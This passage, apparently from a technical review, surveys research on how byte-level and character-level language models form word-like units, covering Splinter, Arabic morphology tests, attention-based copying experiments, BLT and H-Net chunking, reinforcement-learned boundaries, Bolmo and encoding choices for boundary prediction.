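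*Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Hebrew word for "to work", which has five letters, roughly l-ʿ-b-w-d, and the root ʿ-b-d. A BPE tokeniser with 2,000 tokens cuts the word into lʿ+bwd, which divides the root. The paper's method, Splinter, first removes the letters that belong to the pattern, one at a time, and records where each one stood. This leaves the root as a continuous string, preceded or followed by symbols for "l in position 0" and "w in position 3", and an ordinary tokeniser can then keep the root whole. The process is reversible, so a model can still produce normal text. Splinter's tokens correspond better to how quickly and accurately people recognise Hebrew words, though Splinter uses slightly more tokens per word.

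Kementchedjhieva and Lopez warned that their findings might not extend beyond English, where a suffix often follows a complete word. Roots interleaved with other letters are an extreme case, because the network can't learn them from word endings. The closest case in Hahn and Baroni's German data is plurals formed by changing a vowel, which the LSTM had difficulty with. Keren and colleagues' good results in Hebrew and Arabic don't show that a model can apply a pattern to a new root, because labelling existing words doesn't require it.

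Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Morphemes Without Borders*. They gave seven chat models an Arabic root and a pattern, with one example, and asked for the resulting word. They used 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with roots they made up. The table also shows how each model's tokeniser treats Arabic news text.

| Model | Tokens per word | Morphemes left whole | Correct, real roots | Correct, invented roots |
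|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 56% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 33% | 95% | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 84% | 67% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.11 | 53% | 43% | 30% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 50% | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 43% | 26% | 10% |

ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, breaks up the fewest morphemes but fails on most invented roots, sometimes answering with a real word instead. It appears to have memorised words rather than learned the patterns. GPT-4 breaks up the most morphemes and does very well. Its tokeniser cuts Arabic into pieces almost as short as single letters. GPT-4o does even better with fewer than half as many tokens, so the short pieces don't seem to explain GPT-4's success.

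Alakeel and colleagues conclude that good alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming new words. The two OpenAI models, though now old, support the claim that it is not necessary. The claim that it is not sufficient is less certain, because ALLaM and the other four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and vary in how well they follow instructions. Fanar, the only one whose developers designed the tokeniser around Arabic morphemes, lost just five points on invented roots, but this could be due to its tokeniser or to better instruction-following. Separating these explanations would require training models that differ only in their tokeniser, including one that reads single letters, on the same Arabic text and testing them on the same invented roots.

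## Word-like units inside byte-level transformers

Attention makes it easier to see whether a network treats a word as a unit. If a transformer has combined a word's letters into one hidden state, later positions can attend to that state instead of the separate letters, and the attention weights will show this. Hahn and Baroni's recurrent networks had hidden units that peaked at the ends of words, but a recurrent network passes everything forward in a single state, so it provides no comparable record of which earlier positions it uses.

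Wang and colleagues looked for such states in a byte-level model with 1 billion parameters. The model keeps a separate hidden state for every byte in all 28 layers, unlike BLT and H-Net, which are designed to group bytes into chunks. The researchers conclude that the model still learns local units much like those a tokeniser supplies.

### Help at the input and in training

The model has no built-in chunks, but parts of its design and training make grouping easier. A plain byte-level model starts each position from one of 256 rows. This one also looks up the strings formed by the most recent bytes, in four extra tables, and averages the results:

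input vector = (row for the byte + rows for the last 5, 6, 7 and 8 bytes) ÷ 5

Wang and colleagues call these hash embeddings. Each table has 32,768 rows, and a fixed formula turns any string into a row number, so unrelated strings often share a row. There are about 12 million possible strings of five lower-case letters, or roughly 360 per row.

Even so, the four tables hold about 235 million numbers, compared with 88 million in the embedding table of Wang and colleagues' subword baseline. This byte-level model therefore has more room than the subword model to store facts about words at its input. Wang and colleagues leave all these numbers out of their parameter counts.

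Only a quarter of the layers use ordinary attention. The rest carry a running summary forward, as a recurrent network does. Each of these also uses learned weights to mix information directly from the last 16 bytes, which is enough to cover most English words in one step.

The training method also helped. For the first 30% of training steps, the model received the average vector for each block of four bytes instead of single bytes, and learned to predict which bytes the next block contained, regardless of their order. A step covers four times as much text this way, so about 63% of the training text arrived in blocks. The blocks ignored word boundaries, so they couldn't teach the model where words end, but they gave it practice with averages of neighbouring bytes. The subword model had neither the extra tables nor the blocks.

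### Copying text without spaces

Wang and colleagues tested where the model attends when it copies a word. They gave it ten phrases to copy, each with six five-letter words and no spaces, such as "quietbirdscrossoceanwavesdaily". As the model predicted each byte of the copy, they measured how much it attended to each byte of the original.

When the model copied words, attention in the middle layers gathered on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same position. A model copying letter by letter would attend to a new position for every byte. The last letter is a natural place for a summary of the word, just as tokenised models assemble a word at its last token. The pattern also appeared when the words were separated by spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and".

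A simpler explanation is possible because the words have five letters. At the "s" in "quietbirds", the last five bytes are "birds", so the model fetches a stored vector for that string. One byte earlier, the last five are "tbird", which hardly ever occurs in English. The input to the first layer therefore already identifies each word at its last letter. The attention may show that the model can locate a word it has looked up, not that it has assembled one from letters.

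Testing longer words would make this explanation less likely, because the longest stored string has eight bytes. Testing a model without the extra tables would rule it out. Wang and colleagues trained such models to measure how the tables affect loss, but they report the copying test only for the full version. Varying the word lengths would also help, since a series of five-letter words has word endings at regular intervals.

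The evidence consists of attention maps averaged over all heads and all ten phrases. Wang and colleagues rescale each row so that attention to the original phrase adds up to 1, which hides how much of the total attention goes to that phrase. They don't report how often the peaks fall on word ends. They also don't block attention to word ends to see whether copying fails, as Yang and colleagues did with the letters of words in tokenised models, so the maps can't show that the model needs word ends to copy.

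### Seven layers on a shorter sequence

A second experiment tests whether the model can work with groups of bytes. Wang and colleagues left the trained parameters unchanged and made some of the layers process a shortened version of the prompt:

1. A separate byte-level model with 200 million parameters calculates its loss on every byte of the prompt.
2. The bytes with the highest losses each start a new span, with about one span for every four bytes.
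3. The 1-billion-parameter model runs its first 20 layers normally.
4. The program averages the hidden states within each span.
5. Layers 21 to 27 process these averages, a sequence about a quarter as long.
6. The program adds each span's change back to the states of individual bytes, and layer 28 runs normally.

In the last step, each byte receives the change from the most recent span that has ended:

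new state of byte i = old state of byte i + change to the last span completed by i

Suppose "the newest" is split into the spans "the" with its space, "new" and "est". The change to "new" goes to its last letter, "w", and to the "e" and "s" that follow. Only the "t" receives the change to "est". This way, no byte receives information about later letters.

The byte-level model's scores stayed close to normal across a range of text and image tasks when layers 21 to 27 were shortened in this way. Shortening did more damage in earlier layers, and performance began to recover when the shortening started at around layer 17. The subword model got much worse almost wherever Wang and colleagues applied the same treatment. They take this as evidence that the byte-level model has learned to build local units first and then work on those.

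The result shows that layers 21 to 27 don't need a separate state for every byte of the prompt. It is weaker evidence on whether the model forms units of its own, because the spans came from another model's losses. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test with fixed four-byte blocks, which would show whether the position of the boundaries matters.

The procedure also preserves the individual byte states, since the program only adds to them. If layers 21 to 27 contribute little, approximating them crudely would do little harm. Skipping them would test this. The shortening applies only to the prompt, and every byte the model generates still gets its own state in every layer. When the model spells out an answer, it can access the letters of the prompt in the first 20 layers and in the last.

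Some of the tasks are also weak tests. In Wang and colleagues' standard evaluation, the byte-level model correctly answers only 35.6% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Guessing would give 25%, so the model would keep 70% of its score even if it could only guess. CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, is a stronger test, because the model normally scores over 99% and could hardly guess the answers.

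The comparison with the subword model is uneven. The subword model's tokens average 4.6 bytes, so it had to combine about 18 bytes, or roughly three words, in a span of four tokens, while the byte-level model had to combine only a few letters. A fairer test would group about 18 bytes at a time in both models. The byte-level model's training had also included averages of four symbols, and the subword model's had not.

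### Training with word-level layers

A model can be much worse at handling letters if some of its layers run only at word boundaries from the start of training. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained small transformers with such layers, using spaces to mark the boundaries. They restricted attention, the feed-forward blocks or both. The table gives CUTE scores for 12-layer models whose first and last layers always ran at every byte. The first column shows scores after further training on CUTE tasks alone, and the second after training on a mixture containing 1% CUTE tasks.

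| Middle ten layers | CUTE tasks alone | Mixed with ordinary text | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at every byte | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Everything at word boundaries | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
| Only attention at every byte | 64.0 | 23.9 | 39.7 |
| Only feed-forward at every byte | 1.4 | 3.8 | 39.2 |

The restrictions hardly affect scores on the general benchmarks, but they can destroy the model's ability to manipulate letters. Byte-level attention preserves much more of that ability than byte-level feed-forward blocks do. This makes sense for tasks like swapping two letters, where the model has to find individual letters and move them.

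The arrangement closest to Wang and colleagues' experiment has byte-level layers first, then word-level layers, and one byte-level layer at the end. With 12 layers, half of them at word level, this model scored only 16.6 on CUTE tasks alone. With 24 layers and more training text, it scored 91.7 on CUTE tasks alone and 51.2 with the mixture, compared with 97.5 and 55.8 for a fully byte-level model. Late layers can therefore do much of their processing at word level, at least in a large enough model, but some skill with letters still depends on access to every byte.

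### Easy bytes and hard bytes

Wang and colleagues also examined how loss is distributed across about two million bytes of text. For a subword model, they divided the loss on each token equally among its bytes. The table gives the percentage of bytes in each loss range.

| Model | Under 0.001 bits | Under 0.1 bits | Over 4 bits | Over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, 1 billion parameters | 23.3% | 56.6% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
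| BLT, 1 billion | 25.7% | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| H-Net, one level of chunks | 22.5% | 55.8% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Subword, 1 billion | 1.5% | 16.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 27.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The byte-level model predicts more than half of all bytes with almost no loss, while a small share are very hard to predict. For losses near zero, the number of bytes with loss x is roughly proportional to xᵅ, so each tenfold range of loss holds 10¹⁺ᵅ times as many bytes as the range below it. In the byte-level model α is about −0.95, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 bits holds only 1.1 times as many bytes as the range from 0.001 to 0.01. In the subword model α is about −0.61, and the factor is 2.4.

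Much of this difference arises because a subword model's loss on a token is spread evenly over the token's letters. Suppose a byte-level model's losses on the six letters of "newest" are 6, 3, 2, 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 bits. One letter is above 4 bits and two are below 0.1. A subword model that gives the whole word the same probability has a loss of 12 bits on one token, which counts as 2 bits for every letter. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte-level losses within each token, the distribution came close to that of the subword model.

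Tokens from three tokenisers gave similar results, though the tokenisers place most boundaries in the same places. Fixed blocks of four bytes matched less well, with too many very low averages and too few very high ones. Tokens therefore tend to group a hard byte with the easy ones that follow it, which fixed blocks do less reliably.

The uneven loss is weak evidence that the network contains word-like units. BLT and H-Net, which have built-in chunks, show almost the same distribution of loss, so the unevenness seems to reflect the text more than the model's internal organisation. The first letter of a word was also the hardest to predict for Elman's small network and for the 64-layer transformer in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (2018).

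Wang and colleagues write that high losses concentrate near the boundaries of the learned units. In the layer experiment, this is partly true by definition, because the spans start at the bytes where a smaller model of the same family had high losses.

Even a small model predicts the easy bytes well. On the same text, the byte-level models with 200 million and 1 billion parameters chose the same next byte 90.6% of the time, with an average run of 9.5 bytes before they disagreed. This matters for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several symbols and a large one checks them together. The subword models agreed on an average of 2.8 tokens in a row, which also cover 9.5 bytes. The two runs therefore span the same amount of text, although the paper emphasises that the byte-level run is 3.4 times as long in symbols.

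### Inside ByT5

Few studies examine other byte-level transformers, and most use probes or measures of influence. Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, studied ByT5 as it translated. They calculated how sensitive each predicted byte was to small changes in the inputs, then compared the influence of the source sentence with that of the translation so far.

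When ByT5 translated, the source text had the most influence at the beginning of each word. That influence then fell quickly, as the model relied more on the letters it had already written in that word. In Russian, where each letter takes two bytes, the source's influence also peaked at the first byte of every letter. If ByT5 translated letter by letter, the source should matter about equally throughout a word, so Edman and colleagues infer that the model uses word-level information. That is plausible, but the same pattern would arise if the first letters of a word made the rest easy to predict.

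Their fine-tuning experiments suggest where ByT5 performs some of the functions of mT5's embedding table. They trained both models to translate German into English and tested them on 204 languages, scoring the translations out of 100 based on matching letters and words. The table shows the effect of freezing parts of each model after some initial training.

| Frozen part | ByT5 | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
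| Nothing | 23.4 | 34.4 |
| Embedding table | 26.1 | 36.3 |
| First eighth of the encoder | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| First quarter of the encoder | 37.2 | 35.5 |

Training on German damaged ByT5's ability to translate other languages, but freezing the first quarter of its encoder (the part that reads the source) largely prevented this. mT5 did not need this freezing. Edman and colleagues conclude that ByT5 does most of its language-specific processing in those early layers, while mT5 can rely on its larger embedding table. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that probes for morphology improve much more after the embedding layer in ByT5 than in mT5. Both results are indirect evidence, since neither experiment shows how the early layers combine letters.

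Dang and colleagues also found that their probes worked better on a word's last byte or token than on the average of all its positions. ByT5's encoder reads in both directions, so it could in principle collect information about the whole word at any of the word's bytes. The result is consistent with ByT5 gathering information at word ends, but it could also arise because averaging blurs information that is clear at other single positions.

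ByT5 can still work with letters when there are no words to recognise, so copying text doesn't depend on any word-like units it forms. Edman and colleagues replaced names in German sentences with random letters, which the model had to copy into the English translation. After fine-tuning on only 400 sentence pairs, ByT5 copied 91% of these strings correctly, compared with 25% for mT5.

*ByGPT5* (2022) applies a similar measure of influence to a byte-level model that writes poetry. It shows which earlier letters affect the last syllable of a rhyming stanza, but only for one stanza by Tennyson.

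### Interventions on a chess model

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* used activation patching to show which parts of tokenised models join the pieces of a word. No one appears to have published a comparable study of a byte- or character-level transformer trained on ordinary text, or to have trained sparse autoencoders on one. Goriely and Buttery looked for word boundaries in the predictions and hidden states of their phoneme-level transformers, but didn't intervene on the models.

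In the closest work, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games. The vocabulary had 32 characters, and a move such as "Nf3" (knight to square f3) took three characters. The larger model, which had 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

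Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random parameters. Accuracy peaked around layer 12. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen chose a piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the hidden states, without changing the text. If the model relied on its representation of the board, it should then play as if the piece were gone. Its moves were legal on the altered board 92.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the intervention. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

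*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also trains sparse autoencoders on chess models of this kind, and reads the state of the board only at the full stops in the game record. Some other characters carry little information about the board, and its state is unclear halfway through a move, such as after the "f" in "Nf3". The model may gather information at particular characters, but chess notation already marks its units with full stops and spaces, so the model doesn't have to learn to find them.

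Karvonen's intervention shows that a character-level transformer can build a representation of something larger than a character and use it to choose what to write. A similar test for words could use Wang and colleagues' copying task. While the model copies "quietbirdscross", researchers could replace a middle-layer state at the final "s" of "birds" with the state at the end of "ocean" from another phrase, and see whether the model writes "ocean" instead. Patching in the middle layers would test how the model uses the state, regardless of whether the word came from a stored vector or from its letters. The phrases suit this test because every word in them has five letters, so the positions line up.

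## Models that learn where to cut the text

Wang and colleagues had to search attention maps for word-like units because their byte-level model keeps a separate state for every byte. Other byte-level models are built to group bytes into chunks. A researcher can print where such a model cuts any passage, without training a probe, and compare the cuts with word or morpheme boundaries.

### Light layers around a large network

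These models process text in four steps:

1. A few light layers read every byte and produce a vector for each.
2. A rule or a small network decides where to cut, and the model forms one vector for each chunk.
3. A large network, usually a transformer, runs on the chunk vectors.
4. The model adds each chunk's output to the vectors of individual bytes, and a few more light layers predict the next byte.

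*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describes H-Net, a typical model of this kind. The 1.3-billion-parameter version has four recurrent layers on each side of a 24-layer transformer that is twice as wide. During generation, the recurrent layers run at every byte, but the transformer runs only when the model makes a cut.

A model that writes one byte at a time has to decide where to cut using only the text so far. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore require that the cuts in the first part of a text stay the same whatever follows. BPE fails this requirement because later characters can change how it splits earlier ones.

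The model runs its large transformer only at the cuts, but a chunk's vector may include information from earlier text. H-Net keeps only the vector at each cut. At the space after "new", the recurrent layers have processed the whole word and everything before it. The byte vectors also reach the final layers by a path around the transformer, so those layers can use letters that the transformer never received separately.

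### Cutting at spaces or at uncertain bytes

The simplest rule is to cut at spaces. SpaceByte (Slagle, 2024) starts a new chunk after any "spacelike" byte, which is any byte other than a Latin letter, a digit or a later byte of a multi-byte character. Every chunk must contain at least one byte that isn't spacelike. English chunks average about 6.0 bytes. In Chinese, the first byte of every character counts as spacelike, so the rule cuts at nearly every character and the average falls to 3.4 bytes.

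The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) cuts where the next byte is hard to predict. A small byte-level model, trained beforehand, calculates H(xᵢ), the entropy of its prediction for byte i. Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for starting a chunk there:

- the entropy is above a threshold: H(xᵢ) > θ
- the entropy has risen sharply: H(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ₋₁) > θᵣ

Suppose the small model has these uncertainties, in bits, as it reads "I met Mozart". The numbers are invented, and ␣ stands for a space.

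| I | ␣ | m | e | t | ␣ | M | o | z | a | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The space rule produces I␣ + met␣ + Mozart. A threshold of 2.5 bits produces I␣ + met␣ + M + ozart, because many names begin with "M", so the next letter is still uncertain. Requiring a rise of more than 1.5 bits gives the same cuts as the space rule.

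Pagnoni and colleagues give a real example, a sentence ending in "George R.R. Martin". BLT's threshold puts "G" in one chunk and the rest of the name in another, because the name is easy to predict after "Ge". The space rule would cut the name into four pieces. *ByteSpan* (2025) notes that BLT's method closely resembles the method for finding words from uncertainty that Elman suggested and Goriely and Buttery used.

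BLT's small model cuts the text while the data is loading, so the main model's loss has no influence on where the cuts fall. In this respect BLT is close to a tokenised model, although it has no fixed vocabulary and can cut the same word differently in different contexts. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) gives the usual chunk length as about four bytes.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to where a model needs its large network. After "12 × 7 =", the next symbol is almost certainly a digit, and ten equally likely digits have an entropy of only log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) tested a BLT model with 1 billion parameters on worked solutions to school maths problems. When BLT could start chunks at only 10% of bytes, its entropy threshold was also about 3.32 bits, and it started a chunk at 16% of the calculated results. The model got 19.0% of the results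 right, compared with 51.8% when it used the same number of chunks but cut after every equals sign. With BLT's default setting, which starts chunks at 26% of bytes, it got 76.8% right, so the problem is most serious when chunks are long.

### H-Net's boundary probability

In H-Net, the prediction loss helps to determine the cuts. Hwang and colleagues start from the idea that a byte's vector should differ sharply from the previous one when the text moves on to something new. At each byte t, the model calculates

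pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

where qₜ is a learned projection of the current byte's vector, kₜ₋₁ is a learned projection of the previous byte's vector, and cos is their cosine similarity. If the two point in the same direction, pₜ is 0. If they are at right angles, it is 0.5, and if they are opposite, it is 1. The model cuts wherever pₜ is at least 0.5.

This yes-or-no choice is a problem for training, which works by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the loss. Raising pₜ from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the cut, so the calculation would find no effect and leave pₜ alone. H-Net has two ways around this. It blends the transformer's outputs for successive chunks:

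sⱼ = Pⱼ zⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) sⱼ₋₁

where zⱼ is the output for chunk j, and Pⱼ is the boundary probability at its cut. With a probability of 0.6, the later layers receive 60% of the new chunk's output and 40% of the blend so far. A small change in the probability now changes the loss, and training can raise it if more of the new chunk would help.

The other technique is a straight-through estimator. The model multiplies the blended output at each byte by its confidence in the decision there, which is pₜ at a cut and 1 − pₜ elsewhere. The program sets this factor to 1 when it makes predictions, so the output is unchanged, but uses the real confidence when it calculates gradients. This lets training adjust pₜ at bytes where there was no cut. Removing the blending made the chunk length fluctuate severely during training and noticeably worsened the loss. Removing the straight-through estimator did less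 damage.

Neither device determines how many cuts to make. Hwang and colleagues add a second loss for that:

ratio loss = N ÷ (N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

N is the target number of bytes per chunk, F is the share of bytes where the model cuts, and G is the average boundary probability. When N is 6, the ratio loss is 1 if F and G are both 1/6. It rises to 6 if the model cuts at every byte with full confidence, and to 1.2 if it never cuts.

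Hwang and colleagues give this loss a weight of only 0.03, and their one-level models averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per chunk against a target of 6. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they trained H-Net with a target of 5 and got an average of 3.95. When they raised the weight to 1, the average rose to 4.97.

### Boundaries learned by trial and error

Dauncey and Wattenhofer take a different approach in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026. Their model decides at random whether to cut after each byte, using a probability that it learns. Training then makes a decision more likely if good predictions followed it. The reward at each byte is

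Rᵢ = log p(xᵢ) − log p_early(xᵢ)

where p is the whole model's probability for the byte that came next, and p_early is the probability from the first light layers alone. Subtracting the early prediction removes much of the difference between easy and hard text, leaving mainly what the rest of the model contributed. The credit for a decision at byte i is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with distant ones counting for less:

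Gᵢ = Rᵢ₊₁ + 0.99 Rᵢ₊₂ + 0.99² Rᵢ₊₃ + …

A reward 100 bytes later counts about 37% as much as the first one. The program then takes the credit at each position and subtracts the average credit at the same position in the other texts of the batch. If the result is positive, training makes the model's decision to cut or not to cut there more likely.

Without the discount of 0.99, this method follows the true gradient of the expected loss on average, which is not guaranteed for straight-through estimators. But the estimates are so noisy that Dauncey and Wattenhofer couldn't train efficiently without the discount and the subtractions. They also need a target rate, usually one cut per five bytes. An extra loss pushes all the probabilities down together when their average is above the target, and up when it is below.

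Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained models with 147 million parameters on English web text. On held-out text, the learned cuts gave 1.297 bits per byte, almost the same as the 1.299 from cuts copied from a BPE tokeniser. Evenly spaced cuts gave 1.376, and H-Net's method gave 1.386. Surprisingly, H-Net's method did worse than evenly spaced cuts, whereas Hwang and colleagues found the opposite. One possible reason is that Dauncey and Wattenhofer used transformer layers to read the bytes. In Hwang and colleagues' own tests, H-Net did by far the worst with such layers.

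### What the cuts look like

Most of the evidence that learned cuts match linguistic units comes from short passages printed with the cuts marked. In Hwang and colleagues' examples, H-Net cuts mostly at spaces. In a version with two levels of chunks, the lower level cuts at spaces and within the first few letters of each word, and the upper level makes larger units, including "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from the same passage, H-Net still often cut between words.

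Dauncey and Wattenhofer also show samples in which their model cuts at spaces and line breaks. A model they trained on Python code cuts at the start of module names but makes few cuts in the text of the Apache License, which is repeated throughout the training data and easy to predict.

Such examples show what a model can do, but not how often it does it. Other examples show worse cuts. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) shows an H-Net with a fixed target that cuts "checking" after "ch", puts "ecking" in the same chunk as "the", and spreads "model" over three chunks. The paper's own model, whose target adapts during training, keeps both words whole. The example is a single sentence chosen to illustrate the new method, so it doesn't show how often H-Net makes such cuts either.

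### Measured agreement

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-NET++*, report some of the few scores for how well models' cuts match morpheme boundaries. They marked the boundaries in 2,000 Persian sentences and compared them with the models' cuts. A plain H-Net had an F1 score of 68.4, their modified version had 73.8, and a model with fixed-length chunks had 31.2.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write that their model learned these boundaries without explicit supervision, but its training loss includes a term that rewards agreement with a rule-based program that finds Persian morphemes. The plain H-Net is better evidence of what a model can learn by itself, provided it was trained without that term. Persian spelling also makes the task easier. Writers mark many morpheme boundaries with the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that still takes up bytes in the text. It appears in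 89% of the training documents, mostly inside compounds, after verb prefixes and before plural endings. A model could do well by cutting at spaces and at this character, but Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama don't report how that rule alone would score.

Their cutting network also reads in both directions, so it can use the end of a word to decide where to cut the beginning. A model that writes from left to right can't do this.

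Neitemeier and colleagues measure agreement with difficulty instead of grammar. Their score, boundary enrichment, is

B = average loss on the byte after a cut ÷ average loss on all bytes

B measures whether cuts fall where the text is difficult to predict, and is about 1 if cuts are unrelated to difficulty. The models were trained on a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics. The paper's own model, SOMBRERO, adds a loss that pushes up the boundary probability wherever the model gave a low probability to the byte that came next.

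| Model | Boundary enrichment | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chunks of five bytes | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| H-Net, 1 billion parameters | 1.19 | 0.670 |
| SOMBRERO, 1 billion | 3.04 | 0.657 |
| H-Net, 2.2 billion | 2.00 | 0.613 |
| SOMBRERO, 2.2 billion | 3.13 | 0.613 |

The smaller H-Net's score of 1.19 is hard to reconcile with the pictures of cuts at spaces. The byte after a space is the first letter of a word, which is usually the hardest to predict, so a model that cut mainly at spaces should score well above 1. The mixed training text and the heavier weight on the ratio loss may have led to different cuts. H-Net may also have cut after the first letter of the new word instead of at the space.

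Neitemeier and colleagues changed where the cuts fell by applying H-Net's blending at every byte instead of once per chunk. This raised the enrichment from 1.19 to 2.61, before they added any loss that favoured difficult bytes.

### Chinese, code and DNA

Hwang and colleagues also tested H-Net on data where spaces are missing or less useful. The table compares the two-level H-Net, whose target is nine bytes per chunk, to a model that cuts by the space rule and a transformer that uses Llama 3's tokeniser.

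| | H-Net | Space rule | Tokenised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: bytes per chunk or token | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Chinese: bits per byte | 0.703 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Code: bytes per chunk or token | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Code: bits per byte | 0.3161 | 0.3163 | 0.3376 |

H-Net has the lowest loss in Chinese, where its chunks average just under two characters. In code, the space rule does equally well, so learning where to cut seems to add little to what the layout already provides.

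On human DNA, which has no spaces or punctuation, H-Net needed about 3.6 times less data than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Its target was three bases per chunk, which is also the length of a codon, the unit that specifies an amino acid in a protein. Chunks of about that length would therefore not be evidence that the model had discovered codons.

These results show that the learned chunks help with prediction, but not what the chunks correspond to, because Hwang and colleagues don't compare the cuts with Chinese words, program syntax or gene boundaries.

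### Bolmo and its two boundary predictors

Training a large byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues converted existing subword models instead. They released the larger one, Bolmo 7B, in December 2025. It keeps the transformer from Olmo 3 and places it between a front end that reads bytes and new lightweight layers that write them.

The conversion has two stages. In the first, which covers 9.8 billion tokens of text, the transformer stays frozen while the new parts learn to reproduce the original model's cuts, internal states and predictions. In the second, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget.

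To copy the original tokens, Bolmo has to look ahead as the tokeniser does, so it compares each byte with the one after it:

pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ₊₁, kₜ))

This is H-Net's formula moved forward by one byte. It lets the model cut after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but leave "World" whole in "Hello World!".

The formula needs the next byte, so it works for a prompt, which is already complete, but not for text that the model is still writing. Bolmo therefore has another predictor for chunk ends in its output layer. This layer includes each of the 256 bytes twice, once as an ordinary byte and once as the last byte of a chunk, so the model chooses a byte and decides whether to end the chunk in the same step.

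Looking ahead also prevents Bolmo from learning its cuts the way H-Net does. H-Net passes its exact boundary probabilities to later layers. In Bolmo, those probabilities would depend on the next byte, and a 16-bit number can easily encode which of the 256 possible bytes it is. The model could learn to encode that byte in the probability instead of predicting it. Minixhofer and colleagues avoid this by passing on only the decision whether to cut, and they train the predictor on the tokeniser's cuts. Bolmo's cuts are therefore evidence of what a small network can copy from a tokeniser, but they don't show what units a byte-level model would find on its own.

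Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, measured how closely such a model follows its source's cuts. Bwen-8B, converted from the subword model Qwen3-8B by the same method, keeps at least 97% of the original cuts in each of 18 languages that the tokeniser cuts into especially small pieces. Like Bolmo, Bwen adds information from the old embedding table to each byte. When Kim removed this information without retraining, the number of chunks in test sentences from 22 languages fell from 3.36 million to 1.75 million. The inherited cuts clearly depend on the old table, but the removal also changes the scale of the model's input, so the test doesn't prove that the table is their only source.

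### Seeing one byte of the next character

One byte of look-ahead gives a model less information in some scripts than in others. In English, the next byte is the whole next letter, but in Hindi, Thai and many other languages, each character takes three bytes in UTF-8, and the first byte does little to identify the character.

Kim gives an example from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. After a consonant, the vowel sign for "i" belongs to the same written character, while the letter "ma" starts a new one. Both begin with the same byte in UTF-8. A predictor that should cut only between written characters must cut before "ma" but not before the vowel sign. It receives identical input in both cases, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart.

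Kim therefore tested an encoding that keeps UTF-8 for characters of one or two bytes but writes three-byte characters as two bytes of UTF-16, another Unicode encoding. The byte that best distinguishes characters within a script comes first. The vowel sign and the letter then start with 3F and 2E in hexadecimal, so the first byte is enough to tell them apart. As a control, Kim reversed the two bytes, so both characters start with 09.

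Small recurrent networks learned to cut between written characters in 17 languages. The table gives the average of two error rates, one for missed boundaries and one for false cuts inside written characters.

| Encoding | One byte of look-ahead | Whole next character visible |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 8.76% | 0.20% |
| UTF-16, distinguishing byte first | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| UTF-16, order reversed | 8.62% | 0.18% |

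Reversed UTF-16 is as short as the other UTF-16 version but does almost as badly as UTF-8, so the improvement comes from byte order, not shorter text. Once the networks are given the whole next character, the encodings perform about equally.

Kim then trained similar networks to copy a tokeniser's cuts, except those inside a written character. With one byte of look-ahead, the new encoding reduced errors by 73% in Korean, 35% in Chinese and between 67% and 99.6% in eight other languages. In Chinese, 103 errors per 1,000 characters remained, about as many as with UTF-8 when the network can see the whole next character, so choosing which characters to join into a token evidently requires more than identifying the next one.

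These networks only place boundaries. Kim did not train a language model with the new encoding, so it's not yet known whether better boundary prediction would improve one. The study shows that when a model finds boundaries better in some languages than in others, the cause may be the encoding and not the languages.

### Can boundaries and knowledge be changed separately?

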